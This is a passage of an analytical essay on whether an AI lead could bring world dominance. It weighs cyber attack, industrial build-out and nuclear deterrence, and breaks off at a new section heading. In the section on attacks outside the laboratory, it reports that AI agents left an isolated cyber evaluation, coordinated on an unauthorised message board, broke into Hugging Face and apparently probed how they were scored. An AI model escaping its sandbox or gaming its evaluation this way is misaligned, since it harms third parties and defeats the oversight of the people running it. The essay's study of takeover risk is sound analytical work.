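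Wu concludes that the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union was too small for dominance, and the state of the American arsenal supports this. The United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs in mid-1947 and about fifty a year later. Few of its aircraft were adapted to carry them, and those would have needed bases abroad to reach most Soviet targets. The Soviet army could also have responded to an attack by advancing into western Europe.

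The United States also lacked the will to fight a war to prevent Soviet bombs. Americans had just fought a world war and had brought most of their soldiers home. A preventive war would have killed enormous numbers of people, and afterwards someone would have had to occupy the largest country on Earth. By the early 1950s the United States had roughly ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower still rejected a preventive war. This suggests that will mattered as well as means, but it isn't conclusive, because the Soviet Union could by then have struck back with its own bombs.

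The monopoly shows that a government can hold a frightening lead and let it lapse. It provides little evidence about how a dictatorship with fewer scruples would act, or a leader who expected AI to bring victory without bloodshed, and no evidence about an AI system acting for itself.

### Acting without knowing what rivals have

The Americans also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In 1948, their intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, about four years later than it did. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI competitors will face much deeper uncertainty. He argues that none of them can confidently predict how far and how fast AI will advance, what new military capabilities their rivals might develop, or how a war would go with adaptive AI on both sides. He expects this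 uncertainty to last until late in the competition, if it ever ends, which makes any strategy that depends on winning everything exceptionally dangerous.

Drexler warns that if one power became sure it was about to win, an adversary might see a threat to its existence and strike first. He suggests that a country whose strategy requires subjugating a nuclear superpower should look for a less risky strategy. He also thinks such a strategy will become more attractive as AI makes everyone richer, because a secure share of a huge gain is worth more than a gamble on all of it.

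This is persuasive as advice for a cautious government but weaker as a prediction, because uncertainty can also push governments to race. A state that doesn't know what its rival is building may assume the worst, which is why Aschenbrenner thinks an early treaty is hopeless.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how much depends on what each side expects. Two states each choose whether to race for AGI. If neither races, both get 3 points. If both race, they get 1 each, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe. If only one races, the other gets nothing. Advocates of racing would give the lone racer 4 points, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give it 3 because being first may not bring dominance.

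With that change, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the one that does better whatever the other side chooses. But a state that expects its rival to race still gets 1 point by racing and nothing by holding back, so racing is never the worse choice in their table. They answer that no rival is certain to race, and that a state which starts racing makes its rival more likely to follow. These points would do little to reassure a government that believed its rival had already started.

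## What cyber attack can achieve without physical force

A government would be most tempted to race if it expected better AI to bring a quick victory with few losses. Cyber attack seems the most likely way to achieve this, because an attacker needs only computers and can reach another continent in a fraction of a second. By breaking into a rival's computers, an attacker might steal information, disrupt services, destroy equipment, coerce a government with threats, or gain lasting control over what the rival does. Only lasting control would make the attacker a singleton, and no state has gained such control over another by cyber attack alone.

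### What AI can now break into

AISI uses two kinds of test to measure how well AI models can attack computer systems. One is a set of separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and it timed experts on more than a third of them. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

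In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can handle was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. A leader seven months ahead could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its follower could at the slower rate, and about 2.8 times as long at the faster rate.

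Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted. AISI can't tell whether progress has permanently sped up, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and both models complete nearly all of them. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps results comparable but understates what the newest models can do.

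Real attacks involve many connected steps, so AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks. One, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them.

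AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Models were told only to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, which a state could easily afford.

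The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of the network's important security features. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Above all, the range had automated protection but no security team, so nobody could notice the intruder and disconnect the machines.

Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

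In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyber capability, the first model it had placed there. The 2025 version of its safety framework reserves that level for models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI uses the classification to decide what safeguards a model needs. In tests that try to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber attacks, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *path to astra*. Those safeguards would not restrain an actor that owned the model and could turn them off.

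Tests on real products gave less dramatic results. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' security skills, asked Astra to attack current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges and 30% of medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be in an isolated cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

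The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. AI agents can therefore coordinate an attack on a scale no human team could easily match, and their owner may not notice for a week. However, METR thought that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them, so the incident is weak evidence of whether they could have kept their access against a determined defender.

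People are also using AI in more attacks. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and could do nothing that ordinary hackers couldn't. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the attacks had, however, become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

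### Theft and disruption

Cyber attacks have been most successful at theft. A spy can choose when to strike and may need to succeed only once, as in the 2015 breach of the American government's personnel office. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with battlefield attacks, which have to work at a particular time and usually more than once. The victim also can't repair the damage, because the thief keeps a copy of the data.

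AI could make a single theft more valuable. Governments keep their secrets in separate compartments so that a spy who enters one can't read the rest, but a model trained on all of them would put much of that information into one file (Lohn 2025, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*). However, theft helps followers at least as much as leaders, since the leader has the AI most worth stealing. A leader that stole every plan for a rival's factories would also still have to stop the rival from building them.

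A cyber attack can cause expensive disruption without giving the attacker any control. The best-documented case is NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in June 2017. It spread to companies around the world and made the data on infected computers unreadable. The American government put the total damage at about $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days. Its staff kept most of the cargo moving by hand during that time. Some other companies needed months to recover.

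The NotPetya attack shows that one piece of software can hurt hundreds of organisations at once, but it gave Russia no control over Ukraine or the companies it hit. It also damaged some Russian firms, which shows how hard it is to aim such a weapon. This difficulty matters to a leader that depends on the same world economy as its victims.

A more recent attack disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which announced the disruption on 27 November 2026. Three days later, the prime minister said that AI seemed to have helped the attackers, though investigators had not confirmed it. The attack took down online services, but regular benefit and pension payments continued. The department's *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* describes how staff handled urgent cases by telephone while systems were brought back in stages.

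Cyber attacks have also supported military operations. They probably helped Russia's ground offensive in Georgia in 2008, according to Bahrami and colleagues. More recently, Caracas briefly lost power as American forces entered Venezuela. In both cases the attacker was far stronger than its opponent and still needed soldiers to get what it wanted. The Ukrainians, who were more evenly matched with Russia, recovered quickly from its modest opening cyber attacks in 2022.

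### Destroying equipment

Stuxnet, a computer worm, is the best-known case of software destroying machinery. Most analysts believe the United States and Israel made it, though neither has admitted it. The worm changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz while operators saw normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, a little over a tenth of those installed.

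Iran recovered from Stuxnet within months and produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. It might have produced more without the attack, so Stuxnet may have delayed the programme. But the attackers never gained lasting control of the plant. They could damage machines only until the Iranians understood what was wrong, and Iran could still buy, build and install replacements.

Stuxnet required detailed knowledge of one plant, and AI could make that kind of preparation much faster. Lohn accepts that cyber attacks could in principle destroy power generators or poison water supplies. He also warns that future attacks may be more severe than past ones, because the major cyber powers have been at relative peace with one another and may have held back. Cyber attacks in a war between them could do far more damage than NotPetya or Stuxnet did.

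### Coercion and lasting control

Criminals often use cyber attacks to coerce companies. In 2021 the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid about $4.4 million to criminals who had locked its data. But a state that submits to a would-be singleton gives up its independence, which is a far greater concession than a ransom, and there is little evidence that cyber threats can force a state to make even much smaller concessions. Bahrami and colleagues quote the American defence department's 2023 admission that cyber capabilities held in reserve or used alone have little deterrent effect.

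Proving a cyber threat helps the victim defend against it, but AI might ease this problem. Lohn suggests that if attackers use widely available AI, defenders could run the same AI against their own systems to see how vulnerable they are. A leader could then make a convincing general threat without revealing any specific flaw. This wouldn't work as well for a leader whose best model was secret, because rivals couldn't test their systems against it.

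Lasting control would be much harder than theft, because the attacker would have to succeed almost everywhere. If each attempt to steal a document has only a 5% chance of success, a thief who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of stealing it at least once. But an attacker with a 99% chance of disabling each of 200 separate military networks, including those that control nuclear weapons, has only about a 13% chance of disabling all of them.

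The common saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once therefore applies to spying but is misleading about conquest. If the 200 networks all ran the same software, a shared flaw could improve the attacker's odds. It could also worsen them, because defenders who discovered the flaw could repair every network at once.

The attacker would then have to stay in control once everyone knew about the attack. Officials can give orders on paper, engineers can disconnect machines, and soldiers can guard a power station whose computers don't work. Bahrami and colleagues cite the political scientist Martin Libicki, who, like Gartzke, thinks that cyberwar can't conquer territory. Libicki also thinks it can't disarm an enemy.

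### Fast attacks and slow campaigns

Lohn distinguishes the speed of individual actions from the speed of a campaign. Copying a file or scanning a network is already so fast that AI can hardly improve on it. AI can do much more to speed up slow technical work, such as finding flaws and writing the code to exploit them. But somebody still has to decide which targets matter, how much damage is acceptable and what to do if the victim retaliates.

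These decisions are slow because they involve people who disagree or haven't worked out what they want. A government could leave the decisions to AI, and Lohn thinks it might do so out of fear that a rival would. It would then be trusting AI with decisions that could start a war. An AI system acting for itself would avoid this delay because it wouldn't need anyone's approval, but it would still face the rival's response.

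AI might also make temporary effects last. Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If an attacker disables 30 systems a day and repair crews restore only 20, the number out of service grows by 10 a day. The outage could continue indefinitely, even though the crews could repair any single system.

This seriously challenges the view that cyber effects are always temporary, but it assumes that the attacker can keep finding ways in. Each repair may close the flaw the attacker used, and the victim can leave its most important systems disconnected. A country suffering a permanent blackout would also have strong reason to bomb the attacker's data centres.

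### How the balance may change

Scholars have argued for decades about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyberspace. Lohn collected nine arguments for each side from earlier work and considered how advances in AI might affect them. He found no single answer and called his assessments preliminary. His reasoning suggests that the advantage could shift between attackers and defenders more than once.

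Defenders can use the same AI as attackers to search their own software for flaws. AI agents could also clean up large amounts of old code, removing many known weaknesses. More skilled AI might then help attackers by finding flaws that people had missed. Still better AI could favour defenders again if it could write software and prove mathematically that whole classes of attack wouldn't work on it.

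Repairing a software flaw takes longer than finding it. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as it finds one, but defenders have to write a repair, check that it doesn't break anything and install it on every affected machine. If a hospital takes 20 days to install each repair, an AI that finds flaws ten times as often will leave the hospital with about ten times as many unrepaired flaws at any moment, even if another AI writes every repair in a minute.

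Some flaws are in old industrial equipment that is difficult to repair or can't run modern protection. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* describes this problem in energy and other essential services. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, and to take internet-facing systems offline if they can't maintain them.

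How much time defenders have depends on who gets the best AI first. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027, because they trail the best models by four to six months, as Help Net Security reports. If the leading companies share their models with defenders, everyone can use those months to make repairs before criminals catch up.

A leader attempting to take over the world would instead keep its best model to itself, so its victims would have to defend themselves with older AI. It would then have the same four to six months to attack. Once the followers had similar AI, they could find and repair the flaws the leader relied on, unless the leader had used the time to pull further ahead or do lasting damage. A rival that expected this might try to sabotage the leader's AI project first.

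Disconnecting a system also protects it, because a hacker can't send commands to a machine that receives no signals. Lohn thinks that AI could make disconnection more practical, since a weapon or factory with a capable model on board might no longer need to contact a distant computer for information. Isolation isn't perfect, as Stuxnet reached the control systems at Natanz even though they were not connected to the internet. But it probably had to be carried in on portable drives, so even this cyber attack needed people at the site.

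### What would still require physical means

A leader in cyber capability could probably steal many of its rivals' secrets and cause costly disruption in several countries at once. It might also destroy some equipment and delay an enemy's projects. But an actor that neither had physical means nor controlled someone else's couldn't occupy territory, arrest a government that refused to resign or stop engineers from rebuilding. Such an actor also couldn't protect its data centres from an air raid by a rival that still had working aircraft.

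There would be much more reason to change this judgement if AI kept control of a large network for weeks while skilled people, with good AI of their own, tried to remove it, or if victims of a real attack couldn't restore essential services for months despite disconnecting machines and replacing equipment. For world dominance, the attacker would have to do this to several major powers at about the same time. Better results on undefended ranges would do little to change the judgement, but AISI plans to add active defenders to its tests.

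The judgement could also change if countries choose to connect more of their systems to networks. Lohn notes that human operators can currently prevent many of the possible effects of a cyber attack and help systems recover afterwards. A state that replaced most of its soldiers, police and power-station staff with networked machines would lose that protection and expose itself to foreign hackers as well as to a coup from within.

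## How quickly an AI lead becomes physical capacity

An actor that can't capture factories and power stations, or persuade their owners to cooperate, has to build its own. Its software lead could disappear before it finishes building them.

### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

AI might speed up construction and manufacturing. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. An AI might talk a novice through a skilled machinist's job, or find out why a production line keeps stopping. Davidson and Hadshar think this could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Tenfold growth is a little over three doublings, so if "a few years" means three to five, output would double every 11 to 18 months.

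In the second stage, robots replace the workers and run factories that build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology, these robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year. The third stage relies on nanotechnology, which does not yet exist in the required form.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used government statistics to reach a similar figure for the second stage. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, started with American tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminium, for instance, covers the ore, electricity and machining used to make it. Binder then added the equipment each industry needs, assumed that robots and computers replace human workers, and calculated how fast the whole system could reproduce itself.

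Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would achieve little without more people to work in them. Robots would remove that limit, because factories can make robots. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The economy would take much longer than that to double, because it would also have to build the mines, power stations and factories the robots needed.

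In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder finds that an automated economy would double in about a year if it reinvested everything and in about 20 months if it reinvested half. With construction delays, the shortest doubling time is still well under two years. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects, the economy would take just over two years to double. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he models production methods adapted to robots, which lowers his central estimate of the doubling time to between four and eight months.

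All these figures assume that AI can already do every job the economy needs, which no present system can. Someone who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder about this work commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is a fair criticism. Tables of this kind have a good record. The economist Wassily Leontief used them in 1945 to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, but he was looking five years ahead, at an economy that still ran on human labour.

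### The slow start

Ten doublings multiply capacity by 1,024. A thousandfold expansion therefore takes about ten years at one doubling a year, or about two and a half years at one doubling a quarter, and longer if growth starts slowly.

Today's industry, which mostly makes other things, will have to build the first robots and automated factories. Binder notes that few autonomous robots exist now, and that the machine tools needed to make more, which cut and shape metal parts, are in short supply.

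A small sector can also grow quickly for years without adding much to total output. Suppose robot-run industry starts at a thousandth of the size of the ordinary economy and doubles every year, while the ordinary economy stays the same size and contributes nothing to that growth. After five years, robot-run industry is only about 3% as large as the ordinary economy. Total output takes about ten years to double, but only about another year and a half to double again.

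In practice, investors would invest heavily in the new sector and speed up its growth. Even so, Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after AGI arrived, and another two years to double again. If the remaining eight doublings took a year each, a thousandfold expansion would take about 14 years.

An AI leader might lose its advantage before it could double its electricity supply. A rival that stayed seven months behind, the average Chinese lag so far, would match the AI the leader started with more than three years before that doubling was complete. To keep its advantage, the leader would need its AI to pull much further ahead in the meantime, or would have to stop the rival in some other way.

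### Build times and shortages

In its model of economic dominance, RAND used building times for chip plants and data centres to set how quickly a hardware gap closes. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects similar figures for factories that could make robots.

| Project | Time to build | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chip plant | 2.5–6.5 years | RAND |
| Data centre | 1.25–5.5 years | RAND |
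| Robot factory in China | Usually 10–12 months, 6–9 at best | Denain and Rivière |
| Robot factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more | Denain and Rivière |
| Converting an American car plant | 6–10 months | Denain and Rivière |

The best precedent for fast construction is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which went from breaking ground to trial production in eight months. The quickest chip plant took two and a half years to finish. In an economy that doubled every year, output would grow more than fivefold in that time.

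Permits can add to these delays, and RAND's slower cases allow for them. Binder accepts that regulation will slow the build-out but doubts that it will prevent it, since a state that refused to allow robot factories would lose them to its neighbours. This reasoning makes a permanent ban less likely but does less to rule out a delay, and a leader whose advantage lasts one year would gain little from a permit granted in the third year.

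Electricity grows slowly because it is already a large industry and new power stations need a lot of equipment. Raw materials are less of a problem for the first few doublings of the economy. Binder expects miners of copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times as much equipment as they turn to poorer deposits, but mining is only about 1% of output, so this barely affects the growth rate he projects. Oil is the exception, because building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the oil that remains. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power could keep growing, but it would take closer to two years than one to double.

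Robot production has its own bottleneck in *reducers*, the precision gear sets that most robot joints need to turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slower, stronger movement. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière calculate that if robot makers bought the world's entire supply of the scarcest types, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times as many as they built in 2025. Reducer makers can also expand much more easily than chip makers because they don't need clean rooms.

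Wartime production gives some idea of how fast factories can expand when money is no obstacle. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. The American synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with government money and wartime urgency.

Denain and Rivière apply this evidence to a scenario in which robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly feasible by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. A humanoid that never stopped would work about as many hours as four people, so 10 million humanoids working at human speed could replace roughly 40 million workers. That would be a huge workforce, but billions of people do physical work. The estimate assumes that people run the expansion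 and mostly leaves out robots building robots, so it is more informative about the first few years than about what might follow.

### Experiments that take time

*Amdahl's law*, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the most an actor can gain by speeding up only part of a job:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that AI can speed up, and s is the factor by which AI speeds up that work. Suppose a new engine takes two years to design and two more for physical tests that nobody can speed up, so p is one half. If AI made design ten times as fast, the project would take 2.2 years instead of four. Even instant design would only cut it to two years, about ten weeks less.

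Engineers could replace some tests with simulations, but they would first need to know that the simulations were accurate, which might itself take experiments.

This seems to conflict with Binder's argument that if people still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of people. But extra workers can't shorten a task that takes a fixed time, as when engineers run an engine for a year to see what wears out. Amdahl's law is therefore a stronger objection to sudden new weapons than to rapid growth in the output of existing ones.

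### Robots in late 2026

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each kind the world made in 2025 and how quickly production had been doubling since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |
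| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |

Robotic arms do most of the serious factory work. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11% from 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). In China, about 72% of new robots went to makers of electronics, cars, and metal goods and machinery, based on figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

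Industrial robots have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But engineers traditionally had to program every movement in advance, which is expensive and works best when each part arrives in the same place every time. AI is making robots more flexible. Binder notes that systems trained on recordings of people operating robots by remote control can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. These are impressive advances in control, but robots are still far from being able to build a factory unaided.

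Estimates of humanoid robot production vary. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026), while Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). Part of the difference may come from what each firm counts as a humanoid. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that Unitree, one of the two largest makers, complains that the other, AgiBot, counts robots on wheels.

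The two firms disagree more about what the robots do. Counterpoint found that 33.6% went to entertainment, 27% to research and producing data, and 19% to guiding people in public places. Manufacturing took 12.8% and logistics 4.9%, together about 3,900 robots in six months. Smart Analytics Global put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%. "Commercial" might include robots that greet shoppers, which would explain some of the difference. World Journal's *中國人形機器人占全球出貨逾97% 大幅領先特斯拉等主要美企* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, notes that few humanoids are yet in real commercial or productive use.

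Humanoid production is growing extremely fast, but mostly for buyers who don't need the robots to replace workers. *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), published by China's state-run Global Times, quotes AgiBot's claim to have built 20,000 humanoids in total by September. But even this article includes a warning from people in the industry that mass production is not the same as commercial success.

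### One leader in AI and another in industry

China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, while the United States installed almost 38,500. Chinese suppliers made 55% of the robots installed in China. China already had about 2 million robots in its factories, roughly 4.5 times as many as second-placed Japan, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). China's position is even stronger in humanoid robots, where Smart Analytics Global attributes over 97% of shipments to Chinese makers. China has more than 140 humanoid robot companies.

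The United States leads in AI, but another country leads in industry. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, raises the possibility that authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race.

China installs about nine times as many robots a year as the United States. If each country's capacity doubled once a year, the United States would, by a rough estimate, need a head start of a little over three years to match China, much longer than its seven-month lead in AI. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together install about 130,000 robots a year, so as a group they would need a head start of about 17 months. Robot installations are only a crude measure of industry, and better AI might let the American side double faster. Still, the comparison suggests that a short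 AI lead wouldn't cancel China's industrial advantage without allies or some way of slowing China down.

The United States has started to limit its dependence on Chinese robots. In late July 2026, it banned imports of new Chinese humanoids, four-legged robots and some of their parts on security grounds, World Journal reports. The ban may help American manufacturers in the long run, but for now American buyers can't import new models from the companies that make nearly all the world's humanoids.

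Advanced chip production depends on companies in several countries, so neither China's strength in robots nor America's strength in AI gives either country control of it. American companies such as Nvidia design leading AI chips, and TSMC makes many of them in Taiwan. TSMC uses lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML, with mirrors from the German company Zeiss. South Korean firms supply much of the memory, and Japanese firms supply many of the specialised materials.

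In the comments on the first part of Binder's series, one reader argued that advanced chips could be the main obstacle to doubling the economy every year. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for slow construction by starting more plants at once. He also admitted that he hadn't studied the matter in detail and that a bottleneck inside a larger industry might not show up in his figures. Another reader suggested that older chips would be much easier to scale up than those that need the most advanced lithography. That distinction seems important because motors and sensors can use older chips, but the AI that directs them would probably need advanced ones.

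### Molecular manufacturing and engineered biology

Davidson and Hadshar's third stage would avoid many of these delays, because tiny machines would assemble products directly from molecules. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for economies that double every week. Some bacteria divide in about 20 minutes under ideal conditions, so molecular machinery can copy itself quickly. Cells copy only themselves, but Drexler proposed in the 1980s that engineers could build molecular machines to make a wide range of products. Scientists can now move single atoms and make simple molecular machines, but nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory, let alone one that copies itself.

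Engineered biology is much further along. Companies already use modified microbes to make insulin and industrial enzymes. But they still grow the microbes in steel tanks made in ordinary factories, and no one has shown that microbes could produce a motor, an advanced chip or a power station. Very capable AI might change this, but there is no good basis for saying when, and either technology would still need physical experiments.

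### Signs that growth is speeding up

As a baseline, the robotics federation expects factories to install 655,000 industrial robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7% a year. If installations instead doubled every year from 2025, they would reach 9.6 million in 2029, and the difference from the forecast would be obvious within two years.

Other evidence would come from the industries that limit growth. Output of machine tools, reducers and electricity would have to grow much faster than usual, and new chip plants would have to open in less than two and a half years. Prices might be misleading, because Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first as investors compete for machinery and construction workers. RAND recommends tracking how fast companies put AI to use, how much they invest in hardware and how much AI improves through use, since these show whether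 a lead has started to reinforce itself.

Humanoid shipments will be weak evidence of an industrial explosion while most of the robots perform at shows or collect data. Repeat orders from factories that had cut their human working hours would be much stronger evidence. Subsidies or a war could also produce one exceptional year. Several doublings in a row, each faster than the last and with less human labour per new machine, would be much harder to explain without an industrial explosion.

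## Whether a leader could remove nuclear retaliation

A leader with far more factories and robots than anyone else would still face rivals that could destroy its cities with nuclear weapons. A rival that could still retaliate after a first strike would only have to refuse to submit, which makes nuclear weapons the hardest obstacle to dominance by force.

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed this obstacle on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, shortly after writing about AI and nuclear deterrence for Foreign Affairs. Winter-Levy said that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will run a greater risk of nuclear war. States care most about their own survival, so a demand that one of them give up its independence is among the most likely to end in nuclear war.

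*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that whether nuclear deterrence survives matters more than who builds AGI first. If it survives, the first country to build AGI won't rule the world. If one country's AGI could disable everyone else's nuclear weapons, that country could demand tribute or annex territory, and its rivals would take great risks to stop it from gaining that ability.

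### What makes a second strike secure

Nuclear powers protect their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and keeping many of them. Missile silos are the main hardened targets. Their locations are known, but an attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy one. Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, but they can take off at short notice and, unlike missiles, can turn back.

Missile submarines are usually the nuclear forces safest from attack. They can stay underwater for months, and an attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers mostly have to listen, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that can move between hiding places. The United States has no such trucks because Americans would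 not accept nuclear missiles on their roads.

Missile submarines and mobile launchers are less well hidden in peacetime. Pimpale notes that most countries keep only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea, and that Russia and China normally keep their launchers in garrisons. A government that feared an attack could send both out.

A country under attack might also fire its silo missiles before the attacker's warheads landed, which strategists call *launch on warning*. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and satellites and radar can detect it on the way, but warnings can be wrong. In 1980, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard that hundreds of missiles were heading for the United States. He was about a minute from calling the president when he learned that it was a false alarm. An American official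 said in 1997 that American policy was to wait for explosions before retaliating. Russia and China have moved towards launching on warning.

Retaliation also requires someone who can give the order. The American command network consists of more than 150 systems, and some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate even if its leaders were dead. Some accounts describe it as automatic, but Pimpale thinks it only passed the decision to officers in a bunker.

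### Better aim and better sensors

Two political scientists, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, have argued for twenty years that nuclear arsenals are less secure than most people believe. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), they used a simple model of a nuclear exchange to argue that the United States could conceivably disarm both Russia and China. According to Pimpale, the modeled attack on Russia required 2,890 warheads for 799 targets and assumed that Russia was at a low level of alert. Russia's forces were also still weakened by the collapse of the Soviet Union.

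Lieber and Press (2017) returned to the subject in *The New Era of Counterforce*, which called nuclear deterrence "neither automatic nor permanent". *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of that article, reports that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. If an attacker had aimed two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead had succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would have survived at the 1985 rate and two at the 2017 rate.

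Better sensors threaten hidden weapons too. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster. Lieber and Press also point out that, during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. They conclude that the most powerful countries should still be able to protect their weapons, but weaker ones will struggle.

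The evidence of vulnerability is much stronger for silos than for submarines. In the exchange published as *Correspondence* (2019), Snyder and Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. The Soviet navy did lose its hiding places for a time, but its submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says that even then the United States could not have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal.

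### Pimpale's argument about cost

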